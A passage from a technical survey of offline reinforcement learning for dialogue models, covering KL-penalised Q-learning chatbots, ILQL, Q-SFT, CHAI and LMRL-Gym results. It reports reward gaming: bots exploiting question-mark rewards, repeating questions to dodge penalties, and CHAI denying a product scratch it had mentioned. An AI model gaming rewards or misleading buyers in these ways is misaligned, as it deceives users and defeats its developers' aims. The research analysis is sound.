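with the sum running over every possible next token a′. The policy chooses tokens in proportion to exp Ψ. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the maximum, so it may seem an odd cure for overestimation. It works because Ψ already contains ln p. Each exponential is therefore the pretrained model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward to come, and the sum is a weighted average. A token with a probability of one in a million barely affects it unless its predicted reward is enormously inflated. If the pretrained model considers all 20,000 tokens in the earlier example equally likely, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the soft value is about 0.5 too high instead of 4.

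### How people rated the chatbots

Ninety people gave 718 ratings of the 2019 chatbots, and 80 people gave 600 ratings in 2020. Each total in the table is the sum of the scores on the five scales, so it can range from 5 to 35.

| Chatbot | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Batch Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q-learning with dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 |
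| Batch-constrained Q-learning (DBCQ) | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| KL penalty with ordinary maximum | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty with soft update | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The two columns are not comparable because the 2019 chatbots started from a better model, which had extra training to keep track of the sentiment and meaning of the conversation.

Plain batch Q-learning produced language that hardly anyone would write. In one example from Jaques and colleagues, a user opened with "hey, what's up?" and the bot answered "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you...". Its next reply began "where did you say to me?" and rambled on to the length limit. Extrapolation error explains the implausible wording, but the bot also asked questions because the reward function scored question words and question marks positively whether or not the question made sense, and the bot learned to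 exploit this.

The KL penalty clearly helped. In 2020, people rated the two chatbots trained with it significantly higher than the batch Q-learning and DBCQ chatbots. The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. The soft update scored higher than the ordinary maximum in 2019 and lower in 2020, but both differences are well within the margin of error, which is nearly two points on each total.

The 2019 total of 11.91 for plain batch Q-learning is probably a misprint, since the five average ratings add up to 10.92. The printed total makes the dropout minimum appear to have made the chatbot worse, but the recalculated total would put plain batch Q-learning just below the version with the minimum. In 2020 the minimum raised the total by 0.68, again within the margin of error. According to the 2020 text, it modestly improved fluency, but in the table fluency falls from 2.85 to 2.15.

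DBCQ's low scores are weaker evidence against batch constraints than they look. In 2020 its replies were the most diverse and least fluent of any trained chatbot in the table, so they were close to random. Jaques and colleagues suggest that its Q-network had drifted from the pretrained model, so its values for plausible tokens were no longer very meaningful. They also concede that the adjustment component, which DBCQ lacks, may be critical to good performance. Fujimoto had approved their version, but *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) soon introduced another discrete form, which beat all the earlier methods it was compared with on Atari games.

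### More positive reactions but lower ratings

The pretrained model was the best chatbot in both columns. The 2019 paper left it out of the ratings table and mentioned in a footnote that quality ratings had not improved on it. The appendix to the 2020 paper gave the missing rating, which shows that the footnote understated the gap. The best of the other chatbots in the table scored 3.92 points below the pretrained model in 2019 and 3.85 points below in 2020, and the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either year.

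Yet the training had increased laughter and positive sentiment in users' messages, as intended. Jaques and colleagues measured these in standard deviations from the average. The 2020 chatbot with the soft update scored 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the pretrained model. In 2019 the trained chatbot also scored higher, but by much less (0.03 against −0.05). When the same users voted on individual replies, they preferred the pretrained model in both years.

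One of the published conversations suggests how this can happen. A chatbot trained with the KL penalty answered the same "hey, what's up?" with "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best". The user called that very sweet, which presumably earned a high sentiment reward. The bot then said twice in one sentence that it was excited. Users reliably thank a chatbot for good wishes, but a chatbot that offers little else is dull. The researchers noticed that their chatbots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, but also more repetitive. Repetition probably explains much of the low ratings, since the biggest gap between the pretrained model and the others was in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the two KL chatbots scored 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small and that the models therefore settled on the narrow range of conversations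 that had earned high rewards in it.

Results from chatbots trained on a single reward support this explanation. These chatbots all used the KL penalty, the soft update and the dropout minimum. In 2020, the one rewarded only for avoiding repetition had the highest total of these, 15.48, close to the pretrained model's 16.03. All eight single-reward chatbots in the published table scored higher than the chatbot trained on the weighted combination, which scored 11.30. Penalties for repetition made up only 30% of the combination's weight.

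High rewards were a poor indicator of a good conversation. Among the eight 2020 chatbots, the one trained to sound positive drew the most positive reactions from people (0.14) but received the lowest total rating (12.05). In 2019, the model that collected the most reward was also not the one people rated best.

Both papers argue that votes were too sparse to learn from and that cues in the text work better. The 2019 ratings support this, with 15.40 for the chatbot trained on user sentiment and 13.00 for the one trained on votes. The 2020 ratings do not, since the vote-trained chatbot scored 14.53, slightly above those trained on user sentiment (14.40) and laughter (14.28), each with a margin of error of about two points. However, the vote-trained chatbot did not get more upvotes than the others, even though it was trained to. Users had been encouraged to vote, so a product that only offers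 the buttons would probably collect even fewer votes per conversation.

### What kept the chatbots below their starting point

The algorithm may not have been the main obstacle. Jaques and colleagues also tested it on Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, running each method 50 times. Their method consistently beat batch Q-learning, DBCQ, imitation and the policy that produced the data. But Cartpole has two actions instead of 20,000, and its reward measures success directly, whereas a user's cheerfulness is only a sign of a good conversation. The test can't show which difference mattered more.

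The published ratings include no chatbot trained on the logged conversations by plain supervised learning. Kreutzer recommended that baseline after the eBay experiments, where copying the log had produced most of the improvement. Copying the log might well have done harm here, since it came from more than 40 experimental chatbots of mixed quality. Without the baseline, readers can't tell how much of the drop in ratings came from the rewards and how much from learning on those chatbots' replies. A run with shuffled rewards would also have helped separate the two effects.

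The researchers selected the final models using their own reactions to new replies as well as the log. For each 2020 chatbot, they saved versions from three points in training, talked to them and kept the one they liked best. They chose among three sets of reward weights in the same way. This required far fewer judgements than online training would have. The margins of error on the raters' scores don't account for chance variation between training runs, so small differences between the chatbots mean little.

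The KL penalty had the most lasting influence of these ideas. Natasha Jaques had used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence models. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces the penalty in today's RLHF to that work and the 2020 paper. By 2026 many developers used only a small penalty, or none when training models for reasoning or tool use, where a program can check the answer and the model has less opportunity to exploit a faulty reward.

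Later offline methods mostly dropped this form of Q-learning. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) objected that it needs a second language model's probabilities throughout training, which adds complexity and another source of error. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses two popular alternatives. One is implicit language Q-learning. The other trains the Q-value of each recorded action to match the total discounted reward that followed it. This target has no maximum, so it avoids the upward bias, but the values describe how well the logged conversations went from each point on, not how well a better chatbot could have continued them.

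## Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL)

Each update of the MIT chatbots' Q-values covered all 20,000 possible next tokens, although the log usually contained only one of them in a given context. Snell and colleagues proposed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) as a simpler alternative. It approximates the maximum Q-value over logged tokens only, and training uses no new samples or labels. During generation, the learned values adjust the probabilities of an ordinary imitation policy, so no separate policy has to be trained.

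### An approximate maximum over logged actions

ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning, a general offline algorithm that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021. It learns a Q-value for each logged token and a state value for each point in the text. The loss for the Q-values is the squared error in the recursion from the first section:

L_Q = average over the log of (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

This contains no maximum. The preference for good actions comes from the loss for the state value:

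L_V = average over the log of w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The weight w is τ if the logged action's Q-value is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. The V that minimises this loss is the τ-expectile. When τ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the data (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

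Suppose one logged action in ten is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the average is 0.1. With τ at 0.9, the error on the good action has a weight of 0.9, and the errors on the nine others have weights of 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total. The weighted errors therefore balance at V = 0.5. With τ at 0.99, V would be about 0.92. Snell and colleagues set τ between 0.7 and 0.9 on two of their tasks and at 0.6 on the third, which in this example would put V between 0.14 and 0.5. These settings therefore put ILQL's target above the value of the average logged action but well below that of the best.

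Using separate losses for Q and V helps to distinguish a good reply from a lucky reaction. The same reply may please one person and annoy another. The Q loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the Q-value averages over people's reactions. Only the V loss is optimistic, and it applies that optimism to the choice among replies. The separation is imperfect in practice because almost every conversation history in a log is unique and has a single recorded next token, so both losses depend on how well the network generalises between similar histories.

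### Joining parts of different conversations

Suppose a customer-support log contains two conversations. In the first, the chatbot asks for the order number (reward 0) and then recites the returns policy (reward 0). In the second, it annoys the customer by asking them to repeat the complaint (reward −0.5) and then sends a replacement (reward 1). Both customers give their order number after the chatbot's first message, so its second reply follows nearly the same situation in both conversations.

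The two logged conversations have total rewards of 0 and 0.5. Filtering whole conversations would keep the second one, and a model trained on it would copy the annoying opening. Value learning evaluates each step separately. At the shared position, the logged actions are worth 0 and 1, and their 0.9-expectile is 0.9. With γ at 1, asking for the order number is worth 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, and asking for the complaint again is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. The trained chatbot would ask for the order number and then send the replacement, for a total reward of 1, higher than in either logged conversation.

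An ordinary average would also have ranked the better opening higher here, at 0.5 against 0. The expectile matters when good continuations are rare. If only one logged conversation in ten went on from the order number to a replacement, the average would value that opening at only 0.1, and an immediate voucher that always earned 0.3 would look better. The 0.9-expectile would value the opening at 0.5, so the chatbot would choose it and then send the replacement.

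Snell and colleagues use the term "single-step reinforcement learning" for learning with the average, because it improves on the logging policy only once. ILQL's recursion feeds each improvement into the values of earlier steps. Their single-step method was ILQL with τ set to 0.5, so comparing it with ILQL at a higher τ shows what the additional rounds of improvement contribute.

### From values to text

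The value model started from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, and added three small networks, or heads, on top. Two heads each output a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and the third output the state value. Training used the lower of the two Q-values as its target, with a slowly updated copy of the model for stability. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward ten tokens ahead kept about 90% of its weight.

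The two losses evaluate Q only at logged tokens, but writing new text requires a Q-value for every token, and those of unlogged tokens could again be far too high. ILQL therefore adds a conservative term, borrowed from a method called conservative Q-learning:

L_C = average over the log of −α · ln( exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The term is the usual loss for training a language model, with Q-values in place of the model's scores, and α sets its strength. If a logged token and an unlogged one both have a Q-value of 0, and a second unlogged token has an erroneous value of 2, the term raises the logged token's value and lowers the other two, with a gradient about seven times as large for the token valued at 2 as for the other unlogged token.

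To write, ILQL combines the values with an imitation policy, π₀, trained on the same log:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(λ · [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

The difference Q − V is the token's advantage, and the multiplier λ sets how strongly the advantage changes the token's probability. If the imitation policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5, and λ is 2, then multiplying each probability by e^(λ(Q − V)) gives 0.6 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.22 and 0.4 × e¹ ≈ 1.09. After rescaling to add up to 1, the new probabilities are about 0.17 and 0.83.

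V(s) is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled and matters only during training. With λ at zero, the model writes the same way as the imitation policy, and as λ grows it picks the token with the highest Q-value more often. At each step, the formula gives the policy that maximises the expected Q-value minus a KL penalty of strength 1/λ. The MIT group had to fix the penalty's strength before training, whereas a developer using ILQL can change it afterwards.

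### Wordle

The first tests used Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right. The player lost one point for every wrong guess.

Snell and colleagues first built a log to expose the weakness of single-step learning. A strong strategy supplied 9% of the games. Another 45.5% began with the strong strategy's first two guesses and then repeated them, and the rest came from a mediocre strategy. The strong opening was therefore followed by wasted guesses in about five out of six of the games that used it. ILQL more often gave the strong opening the higher Q-value, while single-step learning ranked the mediocre strategy's moves higher. The result confirms the mechanism, but the researchers designed the data to produce it and reported Q-values for this log rather than game scores.

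A more natural log came from 214,930 games that people posted on Twitter. The posts showed the colours of the squares but not the words, so the researchers filled in words that would have produced those colours, drawn from a list of 200. ILQL scored −2.13, single-step learning −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and plain fine-tuning −2.61, with an uncertainty of about 0.03 on each score. A strategy that always picked the most informative word scored −1.75.

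The filtered score came from keeping the best half of the games. Keeping only the best 10% or 30% gave about −3, which was worse than training on all the games. Those models had less data, and a game that ends quickly may have involved a lucky guess, which is a poor example to copy.

### Visual Dialogue

In Visual Dialogue, a questioner who has read only a caption asks about a picture that the answerer can see. The logged dialogues were between humans, but in the tests a model answered the questions and a program tried to identify the picture from the answers by ranking candidates. The questioner lost a point per turn until the program placed the true picture above half of the pictures that had initially ranked higher.

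The data were already close to optimal for this standard reward, so Snell and colleagues added two rewards for which the data were poorly suited. The first deducted two more points whenever the answerer said exactly "yes" or "no". The second was stricter and also penalised answers containing words such as "maybe", "looks" or "can't".

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
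|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step value learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard reward, ILQL did not score highest, and the differences between methods were about the size of the margins of error (around 0.13). With the yes/no penalty, it scored 5.28 points higher than plain fine-tuning. Single-step learning accounted for 4.94 of those points, so most of the gain came from learning values rather than from improving them over several steps. Multiple steps added more under the stricter penalty, about one point.

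The comparison slightly favours ILQL, because its figures are the best of 12 settings and those for single-step learning are the best of four. A higher τ didn't help with the yes/no penalty either. At τ = 0.9, ILQL's best score was −5.89, practically the same as single-step learning's.

The questioner did learn to avoid the penalised answers, with almost no loss of standard reward. In one of the published dialogues, a questioner did so by asking what colour people's shirts were, then what colour their trousers were, and then repeating both questions. Such questions rarely get a "yes" or "no". Repeating them would annoy a real person, but the simulated answerer does not lose patience.

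### Which parts of ILQL mattered

The cleanest test of the expectile replaced it with an ordinary maximum over all tokens and left the rest of the loss unchanged. The score with the yes/no penalty fell from −5.57 to −7.32, even though the loss still included the conservative term that restrains unlogged tokens. The MIT group's KL method reached only −10.05. It was unstable in these experiments and often produced incomprehensible text, although Snell and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped.

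They also compared ways of turning the learned values into a policy. Implicit Q-learning normally finishes by training a policy on the logged actions, with each action weighted by exp(λ · advantage). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this step as part of the algorithm. With λ at 16, a token with an advantage of 0.5 has a weight of about 3,000 and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of about 0.0003, so a few tokens can dominate training.

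| λ | ILQL decoding | Advantage-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.65 | −5.96 |
| 8 | −5.92 | −11.75 |
| 16 | −5.69 | −12.11 |

Both columns use values trained with τ at 0.7. Advantage-weighted training did better at the lowest multiplier but worse than plain fine-tuning at the other two. ILQL's decoding improved steadily, and a developer can adjust it without retraining.

ILQL achieved its best Visual Dialogue score, −5.57, by always choosing the token with the highest Q-value, without using the imitation policy. In Wordle, the same rule lost every game. This is probably because the conservative term had a strength of 1 for Visual Dialogue but only 0.0001 for Wordle, which left the values of unlogged letters almost unrestrained. The imitation policy therefore acts as a second safeguard when the conservative term is weak.

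ILQL scored −5.57 and took 5 seconds per dialogue. Choosing among whole replies instead of tokens scored −5.89 and took 22 seconds. CHAI, an earlier method for negotiation that also scores whole replies, matched ILQL's score but took 12 seconds.

ILQL took about twice as much training time as supervised learning. Training required three transformers (the imitation policy, the value model and its slowly updated copy), and generating text required the first two. With GPT-2 small, every run fit on one GPU and finished within three days. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a second network of the same size would be a much greater computational burden.

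### Reddit comments

The third task used four million Reddit comments and involved single replies rather than conversations. For one reward, OpenAI's toxicity filter gave each comment 0, −5 or −10. The other reward was 10 for comments with positive votes and 0 for those with negative votes. ILQL scored a perfect 0 for toxicity, compared with −0.74 for training on only the non-toxic comments. For votes, it scored 9.83 out of 10, compared with 7.06 for training on only the positively rated comments.

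These scores came with a large loss of variety in the replies. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different replies. An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to about seven equally likely replies.

| Method | Toxicity score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | 138 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 81 |
| Single-step learning, λ = 4 | −0.34 | 111 |
| ILQL, λ = 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
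| ILQL, λ = 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| ILQL, λ = 32 | 0.00 | 2 |

ILQL achieved its perfect score at a higher multiplier, where its output had little variety. The results at lower multipliers are more convincing. At λ = 8, ILQL's output was about as varied as that of filtered fine-tuning and much less toxic. Single-step learning did about as well, which is unsurprising because the task involves choosing only one reply.

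For votes, ILQL has no such advantage. Its score of 9.83 came with an entropy of 0.18, so it gave almost the same reply every time. At the lowest multiplier, its replies were still less varied than those from filtered fine-tuning (an entropy of 39 nats against 101) and scored lower (6.29 against 7.06). The models trained for votes scored −5.00 on the toxicity scale with no variation, so the filter apparently rated every comment they wrote moderately toxic.

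Value learning also worked better than filtering when labels were unreliable. Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as either harmless or highly toxic. About half of them then passed the filter into the training data, and the filtered model's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61. ILQL scored −0.23 at λ = 8, with only slightly less variety than the filtered model. A value model can average the conflicting labels of similar comments and learn that such comments are risky. Averaging would not have helped with the eBay ratings, however, because it removes random errors only if the ratings also contain a real signal.

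All these scores are automatic. The toxicity scores came from the same filter that supplied the rewards, and the votes were predicted by a classifier, not cast by Reddit users. In a small study, 41 people checked some of the comments for toxicity. They marked 4 of 164 ILQL comments toxic at λ = 4 and none of 164 at λ = 32, compared with 12 of 158 from filtered fine-tuning and 43 of 159 from plain fine-tuning. These ratings support the toxicity result even at λ = 4, where ILQL's comments are more varied. The raters could not reliably judge which comments would get votes, because they didn't know the conversations or the communities.

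Live conversations with people exposed the MIT chatbots' faults, but ILQL's published tests include none. The results show that ILQL can optimise a reward from a log, but not that people would enjoy talking to the trained model.

### Q-SFT: learning values as probabilities

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argued that value heads are a poor fit for pretrained language models. A new head starts with random weights, so it has to learn values from scratch, although the model already knows in detail which words are plausible. The head also learns by regression towards targets that keep changing, because each target depends on the network's own current values. Hong and colleagues suspected that these two problems were why Q-learning often did worse than plain supervised learning on language tasks.

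Q-SFT stores the values in the model's token probabilities. In ordinary supervised training, each logged token has a weight of 1. In Q-SFT, its weight is an estimate of its Q-value, and the remaining weight goes in equal parts to all the other tokens. The researchers scale the rewards so that no total exceeds 1. The trained probability p is then roughly the logging policy's probability μ multiplied by the Q-value. If the logging policy chose a token 40% of the time and its Q-value is 0.5, the model learns a probability of about 0.2, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the value. The weight for a logged token comes from that division at the next step:

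weight = r + γ · max over a′ of p(a′ | s′) / μ(a′ | s′)

Hong and colleagues prove that, without sampling error, p lies between μ times the true optimal Q-value and that Q-value itself, except for tokens with negligible values, so p is a conservative estimate. However, the weights use p/μ rather than p, and the maximum is again over all tokens. If half the weight at some step is split evenly among 50,000 other tokens, each receives a probability of about 0.00001. For a token that the logging policy would choose once in a million times, p/μ would then be 10, although no value can exceed 1. An implementation has to guard against such cases.

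To generate text, Q-SFT weights an imitation policy's probabilities by exp(λ · p), so it still needs two models. The language-game experiments used GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, where players lose a point for every question that is not a correct guess, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and plain supervised learning −17.3. In chess, Q-SFT scored 0.15, ILQL 0.09 and supervised learning 0.11. In Wordle, ILQL scored slightly higher than Q-SFT, at −2.08 against −2.11.

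ILQL did worse on household tasks in a simulated environment that combined text with images. It succeeded less often than plain supervised learning on four of the six task types, while Q-SFT did at least slightly better than both on all six. Each score came from only 100 attempts, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Another experiment tested directly whether Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining, using a tenth of the Twenty Questions data and versions of GPT-2 two and five times larger. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew, as the researchers had predicted. But the chess models started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain Q-SFT's advantage there. Simulated partners and game programs again replaced people, and GPT-3.5 played both sides in the Twenty Questions log.

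### Value learning after Q-SFT

ILQL remains in use as a method and a baseline. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses ILQL's expectile loss to value whole utterances instead of tokens. It then trains a policy with advantage weights, a step that was very sensitive to λ in the ILQL experiments. Its results do not directly conflict with ILQL's because it gives each whole utterance a single weight.

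The instability of value learning has no general solution yet. Value estimates can diverge when a method uses off-policy data, a neural network (or other approximation) and targets built from the network's own estimates, a combination known as the deadly triad. ILQL and Q-SFT both have all three. ILQL's expectile and conservative term limit the instability. Q-SFT's loss may be more stable, but Hong and colleagues support that claim mainly with final scores and a few learning curves. Unlike Snell and colleagues, they do not report how much the results vary across settings.

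Reading Q-values directly from a model's log-probabilities also removes the separate head. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the direct version unstable, because each change in the policy also changes the learning target. It instead learns only the change relative to the previous policy. The method samples several new replies to each prompt, so its results are limited evidence about training on a fixed log.

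Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, still describe value-based methods as largely unexplored for language models. They suggest that developers have had little reason to use these methods. A developer can instead draw many replies to the same prompt and compare their scores, which takes more computing but avoids keeping a second large network, the value model, in memory. This works only when a program or reward model can score the replies, not when their value depends on a customer's answer.

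Offline training can also be unstable without Q-learning. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models on 8,321 logged programs, raising the probability of better programs and lowering the probability of worse ones. They chose this approach partly because they believed ILQL's policy extraction was unstable, although Snell and colleagues had reported that problem for advantage-weighted training, not for ILQL's own decoding. The smallest model improved for four passes through the data, but by the seventh it solved none of the test problems. All the model families collapsed similarly when trained for too long.

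Some recent methods reduce the number of separate value estimates. Yang and colleagues describe *ShiQ* (2025) as carrying rewards back over several tokens at a time. Another method, trajectory Bellman residual minimisation, uses one error for the whole reply. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain why this can work on replies from another policy. Under a KL penalty, the best policy makes the following quantity equal for every possible reply to a prompt:

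reward − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

For example, suppose the imitation policy gives two replies equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. For both replies, the reward minus β times the log of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the imitation policy's is 0.62. Training can therefore reduce the differences in this quantity between logged replies to the same prompt, regardless of which policy wrote them. This requires no importance weights or value head.

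The method needs more than one reply to each prompt so that it can compare them, but a chat log often contains only one. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the basic version also requires the log to cover every policy that training might consider. With a small change that pulls the model towards the logged replies, the log has to cover only the policy that the model is meant to match. Their analysis also assumes that the same action always has the same result, which is not true of conversation. A method that treats the whole exchange as one sequence may credit a reply for a good outcome that was due to a cooperative customer.

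## Negotiation and other long dialogues without a live partner

The case for offline training is strongest in dialogues such as negotiation. A program can score a new translation, but someone has to make a counter-offer of $180 to a buyer to find out whether it would have sold a bicycle. Practising on real buyers is slow and loses sales, so researchers have trained models on recorded negotiations, simulated the buyer with another model, or combined the two.

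### CHAI: ranking whole replies

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to sell second-hand goods. Their log contains negotiations over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements, with online workers playing buyer and seller. Each player could send a message, make a formal offer, or end the negotiation by accepting or rejecting the other's offer.

The chatbot, as seller, received a reward of ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation failed. A sale at 70% of the list price therefore earned a reward of 7. Holding out for the full price would be better only if the buyer agreed more than 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

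CHAI divides the work between two models. GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned on the recorded negotiations, is the imitation policy and proposes replies with a placeholder for any price. A small network estimates the Q-value of each proposal. Choosing a reply takes three steps:

1. GPT-2 writes five candidate replies, and the program draws five candidate prices.
2. The Q-network scores all 25 combinations.
3. The program picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q).

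Always choosing the highest score had made the replies too uniform.

In training, the action a is a whole reply, and the next state s′ includes the buyer's recorded answer:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over i of Q(s′, aᵢ)

The maximum covers only a few replies aᵢ that GPT-2 proposes, which limits the overestimation seen in the MIT chatbots. One variant adds a conservative term like ILQL's, and another learns to propose prices close to the recorded ones. Training uses new replies from the imitation policy, but no new human turns or judgements. Because no buyer answered these replies, their values depend on how well the network generalises from recorded ones.

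### CHAI's results with simulated buyers and with people

Verma and colleagues tested CHAI on five automated buyers. Two followed rules, and one of these was designed to be stingy. The other three were trained with reinforcement learning to get a good price, a fair price or a long conversation. These three also served as sellers for comparison with CHAI. They choose a category of reply, such as a greeting or counter-offer, and then retrieve suitable text.

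| Seller | Negotiations ending in a sale | Revenue as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with conservative term | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Retrieval agent trained for price | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Retrieval agent trained for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |

Revenue counts a failed sale as zero. Ranking GPT-2's proposals tripled the revenue GPT-2 earned. CHAI with the conservative term made significantly more sales than the best retrieval agent but earned practically the same revenue. It was also more consistent across buyers, whereas the agent trained for price sold almost nothing to three of the five buyers and got the full list price from the other two.

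A smaller experiment with one rule-based buyer suggests that the Q-values were too high. A version of CHAI rewarded only for the sale price, with no penalty for failure, earned the lowest revenue of five versions (0.29) and sold only 34% of the time. Its reward was ten times the revenue, so with accurate Q-values it should have earned the most. It probably overestimated how often this buyer would accept a high price, perhaps because the people in the log had been more flexible. A penalty larger than −20 raised revenue from 0.51 to 0.68, so it may have offset the overestimate.

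Sixteen volunteers then negotiated twice with each of three sellers and rated them on four five-point scales. CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20, compared with 12.84 for GPT-2 alone and 11.25 for the retrieval agent trained for price. CHAI was rated only slightly more fluent than GPT-2 but much more coherent (3.91 against 2.66). In one negotiation over a flat, GPT-2 alone had asked for $2,200 after the buyer offered $3,000.

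Unlike the MIT chatbots, CHAI scored above its imitation policy. Its reward measured success at the task instead of signs of a cheerful user, and its log came from people instead of experimental chatbots. However, the ratings measure how the conversation seemed, and the revenue figures come from automated buyers. When one volunteer bargained over a wireless access point advertised at a "firm" $65, CHAI immediately asked for $52 and eventually accepted $35. It also mentioned a scratch on the device, then denied the scratch when the buyer brought it up. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not encourage CHAI to be truthful.

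### Whole replies or single tokens

Treating each reply as one action, rather than each token, greatly reduces the number of decisions in a dialogue. Ten replies of 20 tokens each become ten decisions instead of 200. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward ten replies away keeps 90% of its value, compared with only 13% when each token is a decision.

Long sequences can also require much more data when the log records only the final outcome. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that when each sequence of H steps has a single label, coming within ε of the best policy's total reward can require on the order of H⁴/ε² sequences, even with good coverage. If the label shows only whether every step succeeded, the number can grow as 2^H, which is about a thousand for 10 steps and a million for 20. These are worst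 cases, and the tokens in a sentence are far from independent decisions, but the results are a reason to prefer fewer steps.

A method that scores whole replies cannot score every possible one, so CHAI can choose only among its candidates. ILQL evaluates every possible next token at once and can assemble a reply that was not proposed in advance. If the imitation policy writes a particular good reply 1% of the time, five samples have a 5% chance of including it. A hundred samples would have a 63% chance but take 20 times as much computation.

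Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, combine the two levels. They train a Q-function on logged conversations to predict the total discounted reward that follows each whole reply. The policy then writes new replies to recorded dialogues, and the Q-function serves as the reward model. Ordinary token-by-token reinforcement learning trains the policy to favour replies with higher scores. Training needs no live partner because the Q-function estimates the reward from the rest of the conversation.

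Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy's in every situation, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. The guarantee requires accurate Q-values. If the logging policy nearly always gave the same reply, the Q-values of other replies are little more than guesses. They therefore suggest prompting the deployed model to vary its tone, length and use of emojis. They also collect new conversations after each round, since repeated improvement on one batch can lead the policy to give replies the data doesn't cover. Their method outperformed the alternatives in six negotiation tasks, but a language model played the other side.

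### LMRL-Gym: comparing methods on the same tasks

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of eight tasks, each with a fixed log and a simulated partner or game. Five are text games. In the three dialogue tasks, the model identifies one of 158 objects by asking yes-or-no questions, identifies a city by asking open questions, or sells a car. The car buyers may want a discount, particular features or a quick conversation.

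For each guessing game, GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of 1,000 conversations. The researchers fine-tuned one smaller model on the questions and another on the answers, then generated a log of 100,000 conversations between the two. The answering model was also the partner in the tests. The researchers built the car-selling task in a similar way, with 19,000 conversations. A model trained on one of these logs is therefore tested with the same partner that appears in the log, whereas a real shop's customers may change.

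The comparison included plain imitation, filtered imitation, ILQL and a return-estimation method that fits Q-values directly to the rewards that followed each action. Online PPO interacted with the partner or game during training. In the table, 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average score in the logged data and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | Return estimates | ILQL | Online PPO |
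|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House navigation, location shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
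| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

An offline method scored highest in seven of the ten rows. ILQL's near-perfect score in the maze is the clearest evidence that it can join parts of different records, because no logged path led from the start to the goal.

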